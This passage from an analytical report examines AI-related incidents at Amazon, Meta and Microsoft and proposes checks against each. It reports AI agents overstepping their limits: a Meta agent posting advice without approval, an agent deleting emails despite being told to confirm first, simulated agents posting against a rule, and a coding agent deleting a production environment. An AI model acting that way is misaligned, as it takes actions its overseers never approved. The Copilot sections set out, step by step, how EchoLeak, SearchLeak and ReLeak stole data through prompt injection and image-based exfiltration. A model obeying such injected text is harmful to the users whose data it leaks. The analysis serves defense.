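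The blog post and the deleted passage could both be true because they cover different periods. The post covers only outages "over the course of a week", while the briefing note described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025. AI-assisted changes may have caused trouble in the autumn and winter but played only a small part that week. The earlier outage involving Q Developer, which AWS placed elsewhere in the company, may belong to that trend.

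The deletion proves little. An early draft may have blamed AI without support from the incident reports, in which case removing the line was ordinary editing. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions. But the people who prepared the note had access to the incident reports, and Amazon had just denied a similar story in February. Amazon could settle the matter by publishing the causes of the incidents since the summer of 2025, but The Stack counts only roughly one full public post-mortem from the company a year.

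Amazon's insistence that no AI-written code was involved is also less reassuring than it sounds, as the industry newsletter Last Week in AWS pointed out. Bad advice can do as much harm as bad code, and it is harder to trace. Suppose a wiki page describes how a delivery-time setting worked two years ago. An engineer who opens the page can see when it was last edited and may notice that the author has left the company. If she asks an assistant instead, it returns a confidently worded instruction, often without the date, and she makes the change herself. A rule requiring extra review of AI-written code would not cover her change, because a human wrote it.

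### New safeguards and the dispute over approvals

After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff additional training. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If the review happens only when an engineer gets access, it would not cover what an agent later does with that access.

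Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary program covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks against Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, both "deterministic" (fixed rules that give the same answer every time) and "agentic" (AI agents doing part of the checking). Amazon separately updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident.

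Accounts conflict on whether Amazon also introduced a rule specifically for AI. Tech Brew relayed reports that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior developers. Rogelberg (2026), citing the Financial Times, described the March 10 meeting as mandatory. Amazon called it a regular weekly meeting and denied in its blog post that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Amazon gave Canadian Occupational Safety a narrower denial, saying that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change.

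Amazon most likely tightened approvals for critical systems regardless of how engineers wrote the change. An engineer using Q on the payment system would then face the same new approvals as a colleague typing by hand, and Amazon could truthfully deny having a rule about AI. This was also the better policy, because the costliest outage of the week had no reported AI involvement, and a rule that depends on engineers declaring their use of AI gives them a reason not to declare it.

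A 90-day program announced in March would have ended in June. AWS's separate permissions for agents are the most relevant technical change since then. In an October memo to its software engineers, Amazon kept AI usage measures but called them flawed. Terkowitz warns in the memo that treating the measures as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. The memo relates more to the pressure behind the outages than to preventing them, and neither Osmonbekov nor Tilo mentions the outages in reporting on it.

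### How strong the mandate link is

The mandate could plausibly have contributed to the Cost Explorer outage. Engadget reports that Amazon had pushed employees to use Kiro since launching it in July 2025, and that leadership closely tracked adoption against the 80 percent target. The engineers therefore had a reason to give Kiro the task. But no source with knowledge of the event says that they did so because of the target, or that the target explains the role's excess permissions. Roles also become too broad over the years as teams add permissions for new jobs and don't remove old ones.

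The wiki incident gets the same grade, though the evidence is slightly better. The deleted passage, which came from inside the company, connects incidents to AI use and admits that safeguards had fallen behind. The link would be documented if the passage also said that teams adopted the tools early to meet a target. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is consistent with such a link, but the engineer was describing work in general, not these outages.

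The six-hour outage is a weaker case. Somebody skipped an approval process, which is consistent with haste, and the AI target covered Amazon's developers at the time. The target could have contributed indirectly, since NDTV reports that AI had let engineers ship more code and that this had strained the usual reviews. That is just enough to make the link plausible, but no source identifies an AI tool in the change itself, and Amazon had other reasons to be short of reviewers. Roytburg notes that it had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October, most of them middle managers, and another 16,000 in January. If approvals lapsed because the people who enforced them had left, the outage would have happened without an AI target.

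### Which check would have stopped each failure

A narrowly scoped role would have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, whatever plan Kiro produced. AWS would have refused the delete command, and Kiro would have had to report that it was stuck or try something else. A reviewer only has to list what the role can delete in production, compare the list with what the job requires and remove the permissions it doesn't need. Amazon said the permissions were broader "than expected", which implies that somebody had an expectation to compare them with, so the check was possible before December. The reviewer needs to repeat it whenever a role changes.

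Some jobs require permission to delete, so scoping alone isn't enough. For those jobs, the better check is to have a second person approve each destructive change. A colleague asked to approve "delete the Cost Explorer environment in production" would very probably have asked why. The approval has to cover the specific action, because a colleague who only approved the engineer's access to production that afternoon would not have learned what Kiro planned to do.

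The March 5 outage shows the weakness of approvals that exist only as policy. Amazon already had a formal process, and The Mainstream reports that some teams had skipped or relaxed the two-reviewer step. Requiring another signature does little if people can bypass the process, so the deployment software has to reject any change that lacks an approval, with an emergency route that immediately alerts somebody senior. A reviewer could have found the gap beforehand by submitting a harmless, unapproved change and checking whether it went live.

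After the wiki incident, every page the assistant can retrieve needed a named owner and the date when that person last confirmed its contents. The assistant would then omit expired pages or show the date beside its advice. Before launch, a reviewer could have asked the assistant about a dozen recently changed procedures and counted how often it gave the old answer. Dates are an imperfect guide, since an old page may still be correct and a page confirmed last week may already be wrong. Limiting how far an error spreads is therefore a useful second defense, and Amazon's own explanation was that its systems let the error spread too far. If engineers first release a change to 1 percent of shoppers and watch the error count, a mistake that would have produced 1.6 million errors produces about 16,000 before somebody reverses it.

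## Meta: an AI agent's advice that exposed internal data

In March 2026, a Meta employee followed technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum. The change let engineers see company and user data they weren't authorized to see for about two hours. As in Amazon's outdated-wiki incident, a person made a damaging change on an AI's advice, but Meta's agent had also posted its advice without anyone's approval.

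### From a question to an exposure

The original account is The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, by Jyoti Mann, who saw internal communications and an incident report. The incident began when an employee posted a technical question on a discussion forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze the question. The agent resembled OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their accounts so it can act for them. It did the analysis, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the post was labeled as AI-generated.

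An employee followed the agent's advice, which was wrong. The Decoder calls this person a "second employee", while a TechCrunch report reprinted by Ammon News says it was the employee who had asked the question. Both descriptions can be true if the engineer who used the agent counts as the first employee. Neither the question nor the setting the employee changed is public.

Meta rated the incident "Sev 1" (short for "severity 1"), the second-highest level on its internal scale for security issues, where lower numbers are worse. The rating shows that Meta considered the exposure serious, but not that anyone misused the data.

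### Which versions hold up

Most of the coverage is based on The Information's story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, for example, cites only an article from The Verge, which credits The Information. The entry qualifies nearly every claim with "reportedly" or "allegedly". It also dates the incident to March 18, but by then the press was already reporting that it had happened the week before. Articles that repeat the leak are only as reliable as the leak itself, which is fairly strong evidence because it included the incident report and a Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) adds that Meta said the data had not left the company.

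Other versions give the agent a much larger role. According to SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error*, the agent bypassed identity and access management, which controls who can open what, and exposed source code and business strategies. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an incident monitor entry whose text is marked as AI-generated, attributes the breach to AI systems "autonomously acting without authorization". In The Information's account, the agent's only unapproved action was publishing a post, and a person then changed the access.

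Speak's *Meta AI Agent Leaks Internal Data in Security Incident* gives a different account, in which an engineer asked the tool about a confidential design document and it replied with passages from unrelated internal pages. In that case, an agent with excessive permissions would have leaked data through its own answer. This account does not match the forum post, the employee who followed its advice or the two hours of open access, so it is probably a garbled version of the incident. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rejects the talk of an AI "rebellion" on social media and calls the event an operational failure.

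Two other Meta incidents are easy to confuse with this one. In February, Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at the company, said her own OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails even though she had told it to confirm with her first. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta model had exploited a security vulnerability after an outside testing company accidentally gave it internet access.

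The remedy depends on the agent's exact role. Limiting the data that agents can reach is sensible in general, but it would not have prevented this exposure, because the employee could still have followed the agent's advice even if the agent had no access to the data. Gidi Cohen, who runs the security firm Bonfy.AI, recommended such limits, telling Knowles that the incident is what happens "when you let agents loose on sensitive data". His company sells tools for this.

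### An unapproved post and an unchecked change

The agent's mistake was to publish its analysis without the engineer's review. An engineer who asks for an analysis expects to read it before correcting, posting or discarding it. This agent could post on its own, so the engineer had no chance to notice the error first.

Agents other than Meta's have also posted without approval. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline simulations and ran current models in them. In one of these incidents, an agent had edited a wiki without approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna repeated the mistake in 12 of 30 runs, but in none of 60 control runs that lacked the suspected cause. The simulation did not copy Meta's forum, so the 40 percent rate does not apply there, but the results show that a small change in setting can greatly affect how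 often a current model makes unapproved edits.

The exposure required somebody to act on the post and a system in which one employee could open sensitive data to a large group without anyone checking the change. Kumar and colleagues keep a separate category in their registry for cases where a human acted on an AI system's output, so that these do not count as actions by the agent. It contains 36 of their 487 records, 31 of which involved realized harm. That share is high partly because wrong advice that nobody follows seldom becomes public.

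Meta argued that a human could have given the same advice. This is true, since engineers also post wrong answers on forums. According to INCIBE, Meta's statement attributed the problem to inaccurate AI output while stressing that a person had followed the instructions without verifying them. But if a colleague's wrong advice could have caused the same exposure, Meta's access controls were already too weak before anyone installed an agent.

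The argument also omits volume, which matters here as it did with Amazon's coding agent. A colleague who is unsure about a data-access question will often say so or stay silent, because a wrong answer under her name is embarrassing. An agent can answer every question on the forum. No published data show whether Meta's agent made bad advice more common.

Meta also replied that "no user data was mishandled". That does not rule out exposure, because data can be accessible to the wrong people without anyone viewing it. The Decoder reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made data public. Access logs could show whether unauthorized employees viewed any records, but Meta has not released them. The incident was more than a demonstration of a flaw, since a control in actual use failed on real data. However, the only certain consequence was an emergency for Meta, and harm to users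 remains unproven.

### How Meta rewarded AI use

Meta was pressing employees to use AI well before March. In November 2025, its head of people, Janelle Gale, wrote in a memo that performance reviews would cover "AI-driven impact" from 2026. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) quotes her as wanting to "recognize people who are helping us get there faster", where "there" is an "AI-native future". The policy was fully active by February 4, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). In a message obtained by 404 Media, Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president for metaverse products, told employees to use AI to "go 5x faster" and make it "a habit, not a novelty".

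Individual divisions also had numerical targets. According to a Business Insider report on leaked documents, which The Week (2026) relays, the division that builds Meta's creative tools wanted 65 percent of engineers to write more than 75 percent of their committed code with AI. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*, which excerpts the same report, gives the first half of 2026 as the deadline and mentions a target for 80 percent of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt AI tools. A machine-learning division aimed for 50 to 80 percent AI-assisted code, but a manager there wrote that "we are not tracking this via metrics". Meta's token ranking became public only in April.

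It is therefore plausible that the mandate contributed to the incident. The review policy covered employees across the company at the time, regardless of their division's targets. An engineer who answers colleagues' questions with an agent can report that as AI-driven impact, and an employee who constantly hears that AI should be second nature may check its answers less carefully. But no source with knowledge of the event connects it to the policy. Engineers also use agents for convenience and follow forum advice to finish a task. The known targets rewarded adopting AI tools and writing code with them, but none rewarded changing access to data.

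A demand to relax access controls for the sake of AI would be a more direct form of pressure. Knowles cites a Delinea survey in which 90 percent of Australian organizations and 95 percent of Singaporean ones were speeding up AI adoption while pressing security teams to loosen identity controls. Delinea sells access management, and the survey provides no information about Meta. An internal record showing that Meta had dropped an approval step so that agents or their users could work faster would document the link.

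Stronger evidence of pressure at Meta emerged after the incident. In *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, Gergely quotes Reuters on a plan executives formed in January for AI to take over much of employees' daily work. Reuters revealed the plan months later, so it is better evidence of what executives wanted than of what engineers felt in March. An earlier issue of the same newsletter describes managers looking at token counts in performance reviews. Engineers learned of this practice when Meta confirmed layoffs in April.

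That issue also covers a worse failure, in which attackers took over Instagram accounts on May 30, including the Obama White House account, by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send a verification code to their own email address. The assistant did not check that the address belonged to the account's owner. Gergely's contacts inside Meta blamed code that AI had written and reviewed, along with the loss of about half of Instagram's trust and safety team to layoffs and AI training work. By then, engineers were merging such code while worrying that they could lose their jobs for using AI too little. This is stronger evidence of a link to AI mandates than anything known about the forum incident, though it is unclear whether the contacts had worked on the faulty change. It cannot explain the forum exposure, which happened more than two months earlier.

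### Checks on the agent, the advice and the access change

Draft-only posting rights would have kept the agent's answer off the forum until the engineer approved it. Meta would have to enforce this by having the forum's software refuse posts from the agent's account, because telling the agent not to post is a much weaker safeguard. Yue had told her agent to confirm before acting, and it did not. In another of Wang and colleagues' simulations, agents with an impossible task found a shared message board, and 39 of 50 posted on it despite a rule against messaging other workers.

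A reviewer could have found the problem before launch by asking the agent to analyze a question on a test forum and checking whether it posted an answer. Requiring a user's approval also works well in simulation. Wang and colleagues recorded no harm in 135 runs across five models when a simulated user had to confirm actions. However, that user approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired. Meta's engineer might have found the wrong answer convincing and posted it, even with a chance to review it first.

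Labels on machine advice are a weaker safeguard, and the employee followed the advice in this post despite its label. "AI-generated" identifies the source of the advice but not the consequences of following it. Wang and colleagues tested a similar difference in warnings given to agents. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, harm occurred in 58 percent of runs when the warning stated only the fact of the hazard, and in 1 of 40 runs when it also stated the consequence. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm occurred in 83 to 98 percent of runs across the five models. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that labels on advice about permissions should state the possible consequence, such as "following these steps may let other teams read user data; ask the data's owner first".

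The most reliable check is an automatic test on the access change. Suppose 40 fraud analysts can read a table of user records, and an employee makes a change that would open it to all of Meta's roughly 25,000 engineers. Before the change takes effect, software compares who could read the table before and after. Because the table is marked as sensitive and the change would add thousands of readers, the software blocks it until the data's owner approves. The test works whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or the employee, so it is also the best answer to Meta's point about human advice.

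Such a test has to calculate who can read the data instead of looking for suspicious commands, because an employee can also expose a table by copying it to an open folder or switching off a filter, without changing its permission list. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their simulations, where a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed the same figures in an attached spreadsheet. The test also needs accurate sensitivity labels, and a threshold high enough that owners do not have to approve each new team member. A reviewer can try the test on a table of invented records by widening access in several ways.

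If a change does get through, an alert triggered by a sharp rise in the number of people who can read the data could cut the exposure to well under two hours. INCIBE says Meta has strengthened its controls on agents in sensitive processes, but it lists better validation of AI answers, narrower automated permissions and more human oversight only as possible measures. Of these three, only human oversight might cover an access change made by an employee, and only if it applied to manual changes.

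## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a data-stealing email and ignored confidentiality labels

The failures at Amazon and Meta involved internal tools, but Microsoft sells Microsoft 365 Copilot to other companies, so a flaw in it can expose customers who cannot fix it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, and *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) reports 15 million paid seats. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot with a single email. Early in 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails that customers had labeled confidential and excluded from AI processing.

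### What Copilot can read

According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, OneDrive and Office files, internal SharePoint sites and past Teams chats through Microsoft Graph, the interface that links Microsoft's office products. It searches them with the employee's own permissions.

Those permissions depend on who asks the question, regardless of who wrote the text that Copilot finds. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can email them. Because an employee may read the emails in her mailbox, Copilot can retrieve an outsider's email for her just as it retrieves a contract or a message from her manager.

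### How one email could steal data

Ravia's team at Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, exploited this gap in an attack called EchoLeak. The victim did not have to click anything or even open the email. She only had to ask Copilot a question later, during her normal work. Reddy and Gujral, at George Washington University, studied the published findings and proposed defenses for each step. They ran no experiments, so nobody has tested their proposals against the real product.

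For the attack to work, Copilot first had to retrieve the email. Such search systems often turn each passage into a list of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with sections on many office subjects. Copilot violated least privilege, the rule against excessive permissions, by putting a stranger's text beside internal documents. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources by origin, so that Copilot answers from internal material by default and uses outside mail only when the user asks for it.

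Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to recognize prompt injections. It missed this email because Aim Labs had worded the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia adds that training such classifiers takes many examples of real injections, and that good collections are scarce. The case study proposes marking outside text as having no authority, adding detectors for known attack phrases, and using a second model to check for instructions that did not come from the user. Phrase detectors would probably have missed this email too, since it read like office correspondence, and models do not reliably follow such markings. A second model is more promising, though an attacker can try to fool it as well.

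**Private data in a web address.** Copilot now had the stranger's instructions and the employee's data in the same input. It followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive item and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server. Any request for that address would then send the secret to the attacker. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company made the model use data from inside it. It is also a confused deputy problem, with the email's sender as the low-privilege user. No safeguard prevented the model from combining the outside text with the inside data. Reddy and Gujral suggest scanning answers for passwords and personal data before the user sees them. That would catch a login code but miss a planned merger date, which looks like any other date.

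Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter recognized only the most common way of writing them. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that also lets a writer put a short reference in the text and the address further down, like a footnote. The filter missed links written that way. The proposed fix is to allow only a small set of formatting and a list of approved addresses. This is more reliable than searching for forbidden links because the programmer does not have to think of every way to write one.

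A link alone would have required the employee to click it. Aim Labs avoided this by having Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which a browser loads automatically. The link filter also missed image addresses written in footnote form. To block this step, the case study proposes strictly limiting where images may come from, or using a company-run relay that fetches only images whose addresses carry a valid digital signature.

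Microsoft already had a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load material from. The policy blocked the attacker's server, but it had nearly 30 distinct entries, and several covered every subdomain of a Microsoft service. Aim Labs searched these services for one that would fetch any address it received. A SharePoint service did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams preview service did so without that condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested the attacker's address with the secret in it. Reddy and Gujral recommend a short list of permitted domains without wildcards, and relays that block suspicious destinations.

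Copilot normally cites the material it uses, which might have alerted the employee. But the email included a request that its recipient not mention it, and Copilot did not cite it. At most, the employee would have noticed a broken image. The case study recommends that the interface always show when an answer draws on an external source. Ordinary software has to add this notice, because an attacker can get the model to omit it.

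Reddy and Gujral also compare eight defenses in a table. By their reasoning, four would stop the automatic theft: a list of approved addresses, a strict content security policy, the signed relay and human approval. They mark sorting sources by origin as failing to stop it, but elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement is correct for this attack, because an email that Copilot doesn't retrieve cannot set off the later steps. This defense has the same drawback as David C's rule on privileges, which is that Copilot could no longer compare a supplier's email with a contract. An exception for explicit requests would restore the feature, but it would also make the attack possible again whenever a user made such a request.

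### Repair and severity

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made initial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May. On June 11, Microsoft published an advisory for the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and Aim Labs released its findings. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer, so it counts as a demonstrated flaw rather than a known attack.

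Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and a separate score of 7.5. The lower score assumes a high loss of confidentiality but no effect on integrity or availability. Both scores measure what an attack could do, not how many attackers knew of the vulnerability.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known attack of this kind on a major AI application that needed no specific action by the user. The basic method was older. In a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of earlier attacks and another case of the lethal trifecta. So Microsoft had reason to test for this kind of theft before January 2025, even if nobody had yet found this particular attack chain.

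### SearchLeak and ReLeak

In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to steal data through Copilot. The attack uses Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that looks for company emails, meetings and files. The attacker sends an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft page, with instructions in the part of the address meant for search words. When the employee clicks the link, Copilot treats the instructions as a prompt and carries them out with the employee's permissions. The Next Web points out that link filters were unlikely to flag an address on Microsoft's own domain.

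Copilot's answer again included an image whose address contained the stolen text. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned the code for such images into harmless plain text, but applied it only when the answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer as the model writes it, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The content security policy permitted requests to Bing, and Bing's image search fetches any image address it receives. Bing therefore passed the data to the attacker, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

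Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives numerical scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Varonis reports a demonstration of the attack but no theft from a real company.

The EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on December 3, 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click attacks that turn emails into data theft. As in EchoLeak, an unread email sits in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot for something. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato knows of no affected customers and quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". The table compares the three disclosures, and its repair dates for ReLeak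 come from *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public since | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Where the instructions were | An unopened email | A link to a Microsoft page | An unopened email |
| What the employee had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link | Ask Copilot a question |
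| How data left | Image, through Teams | Image, through Bing | Image, link to a saved file, or code |
| Repaired | May 2025 | By June 15, 2026 | September 17, November 11 and November 15, 2026 |

Microsoft's repairs appear to have closed individual routes while similar ones stayed open. The list of permitted domains that Aim Labs published in 2025 already included Bing and all its subdomains. Varonis sent data out through Bing in 2026, and Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of Cato's attacks did too. Microsoft made its first ReLeak repair in September, so some route through Bing stayed open for at least three months after Varonis described one.

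Keeping outside mail away from Copilot would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak, whose instructions came in a link and needed no email in the search results. Blocking the routes by which data left would have stopped both, but this gets harder as Copilot gains features. ReLeak used saved files and code as well as images, and according to AIAIAI.FYI the code got past a documented block on outgoing traffic.

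Varonis and Cato both sell security products and benefit when customers worry about Copilot, but Microsoft repaired the flaws they found, so the flaws were real. It is less clear whether attackers ever used them, because a successful attack would have left the victim few signs. The companies involved have reported no attacks.

### The labels that Copilot Chat ignored

The second failure involved no attacker. Many companies attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to emails and documents, but a label alone does not block Copilot from using them in every application. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, content excluded from Copilot in certain Office programs may remain available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes Copilot Chat as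 a way to use AI within Word and other office software.

A company can close this gap with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that bars Copilot from processing any email or file with a given label. Office365ITPros tested such a policy with a labeled message about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The policy worked, but the test took place after Microsoft had fixed a serious flaw.

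For several weeks in January and February 2026, Copilot Chat summarized labeled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when a company had set up the rule correctly. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" but has not explained it further, so it is unclear whether the rule had ever worked in those folders or whether an update broke it.

The control for email was fairly new. A product roadmap entry from Microsoft (2025) announced it in September 2025 and listed it as launched by January 17, 2026, four days before the earliest date Microsoft gives for the failure. The entry names the US government versions of the service, so commercial customers may have received the control at another time.

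Microsoft logged the problem on February 3 as CW1226324. According to alerts seen by The Stack, it identified the code issue and began sending out a fix within three hours. A week later, it dated the problem to January 21. Office365ITPros takes this as the day customers first reported the problem, which would mean Microsoft took 13 days to acknowledge it. The Stack considers it equally possible that a faulty update went out that day, in which case customers may have reported the problem later and Microsoft may have reacted faster. The fix had still not reached every customer on February 19, 29 days after January 21.

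The wording of the first alert may have delayed customers' response. It described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a complaint about poor summaries, so an administrator could easily have missed that a confidentiality control had failed. The first press report, from BleepingComputer, came about two weeks later.

A support portal for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) reposted the notice. This is evidence that the notice concerned NHS users, but not that Copilot processed patient records or showed them to anyone.

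### Why the labels still mattered

Microsoft answered that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because Copilot Chat showed employees material from their own drafts and sent mail. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably included whole threads, with other people's replies, but the employee would normally have received those replies already. Office365ITPros makes a similar concession about drafts, which only their author has seen.

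However, permissions determine which people may read an email, while the DLP rule determines whether Copilot may process it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* makes this argument against Microsoft's defense. Suppose a law firm promises a client that no AI system will process the papers for a merger. A partner asks Copilot to summarize her week, and the summary includes her labeled emails to the client. She learns nothing she was not allowed to know, but the firm has broken its promise.

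Labels also limit what an attacker can steal. An EchoLeak email could steal only what was in the model's input, so it couldn't take mail that the rule kept out. While the rule failed, any injection that got past Microsoft's other defenses could reach labeled drafts and sent mail. A company that had accepted the risk of Copilot because its most sensitive mail was excluded therefore faced more risk than it knew, though none of the coverage describes an attack that exploited the failure.

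In its full statement to The Stack, Microsoft added that its "data protection policies remained intact". The policies remained in customers' settings, but Copilot Chat did not apply them to two folders. Microsoft also conceded that this behavior did not meet the intended design, which excludes protected content from Copilot. It did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed internal boundaries or left any organization.

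The failure counts as data leakage, and it went beyond a demonstration to affect real customers' confidential mail. Its known consequences are smaller than those of Amazon's retail outages, and there is no public evidence that anyone saw an email they should not have seen.

### No documented link to a mandate

Neither failure is linked to a mandate. EchoLeak came from the design of Microsoft's product and the label failure from an error in its code, so a customer's usage target could not have caused either. Pressure inside Microsoft to release features quickly might have contributed, but no source with knowledge of either failure says so.

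The NHS material suggests that staff use Copilot voluntarily. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* asks staff who feel they need AI to use Copilot instead of other tools because of its security measures. This limits their choice of tool without setting a target for its use. The document also forbids them to enter patient or confidential information. In *M365 Copilot FAQs*, a guide for users of the NHS's shared email and office service, the full Copilot licence is an optional extra that local administrators buy. Other customers may have required their staff to use Copilot, but even a documented requirement would not explain the faulty code.

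A mandate could make a customer more exposed to a flaw that already exists. EchoLeak worked only when somebody asked a question that brought up the malicious email. If each question has a chance $r$ of doing so, the chance that at least one of $n$ questions does is

$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n.$$

If $r$ is 0.5 percent, an employee who asks 10 questions a month has about a 5 percent chance of retrieving the email, and one who asks 200, the quota at the Chinese medical-device company, has about a 63 percent chance. This value of $r$ is invented. The formula also assumes that questions are independent, so it overstates the risk for an employee who repeats the same question to fill a quota. But pointless questions can still create a security risk when the assistant searches a mailbox that strangers can send email to. The medical-device company's assistant worked from the company's own records, so its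 employees did not face this risk.

### What a customer could check and what only Microsoft could

Before turning Copilot on, a customer could have tested whether outsiders' text reached it. A reviewer emails a test employee from a private account and includes a made-up detail, such as a fake supplier's name. She then uses the employee's account to ask Copilot about suppliers. If the fake name appears in the answer, text from outsiders can reach Copilot. The test requires no attack and no knowledge of Copilot's internal workings.

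The test would have revealed the condition that EchoLeak depended on, but not the attack itself, and in early 2025 the customer could have done little about the result. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* suggests that a configuration change could have helped, since administrators can usually change a default. Ravia's account deserves more weight because his team built the attack, although Aim also sold protection that customers would need if Microsoft's settings were not enough. The two accounts may also refer to different times. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added ways to keep outside communications away from Copilot, so a customer who runs the test today may have a setting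 to change.

A customer without such a setting could still limit the damage by withholding Copilot from employees who handle the most sensitive material, or by tightening permissions so that each employee, and therefore Copilot, could reach less data. Office365ITPros also recommends a SharePoint feature that hides whole sites from Copilot. These measures would not have stopped EchoLeak, but they would have reduced the amount of data it exposed.

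The customer's own test could have revealed the label failure. The reviewer writes an invented fact into a labeled email and saves a copy in each mail folder, including Sent Items and Drafts. She also adds to each folder a similar unlabeled email with its own invented fact. She then asks Copilot about each fact in every program where employees can use it. Copilot should find the unlabeled emails and withhold the labeled ones. Without the unlabeled emails, the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the rule worked when Copilot's search had simply missed the labeled ones.

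The customer has to repeat the test because Microsoft can change Copilot's code at any time. A single test before launch would have caught the error only if it was already in the code. If the failure began on January 21, a weekly test would have exposed it by January 28, six days before Microsoft's alert. The customer could then have switched Copilot off for the people with the most confidential mail.

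Customers had little chance of catching SearchLeak. Varonis advises security teams to watch for Copilot search links that contain hidden instructions, and users to inspect links before clicking. Security teams can do this if their company logs web traffic and knows what to look for, but few companies did both before June 2026. Employees would have to distrust a genuine Microsoft address because it is long, even though many harmless Microsoft addresses are also long.

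Only Microsoft could repair the injection filter, the link filter, the list of permitted domains or the code that applied the labels. The CVE entry for EchoLeak accordingly has a tag for flaws in services that only the vendor hosts. Outsiders found EchoLeak and SearchLeak, so a customer's expert team might have found them too. But most customers have no such team, and those that do would still have had to wait for Microsoft to fix them.

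Microsoft's own review could have included several fairly simple checks. A tester could have tried every way of writing a link or an image that Markdown permits against the link filter. A reviewer could have checked whether any service at each entry on the domain list fetches an address that a user supplies, which would have identified SharePoint, Teams and Bing before anyone outside Microsoft did. The fault in SearchLeak was the order of two operations, and Varonis recommends cleaning up each piece of an answer before the browser displays it. A tester could have found the fault by slowing down an answer and recording which addresses the browser requested before the answer was complete.

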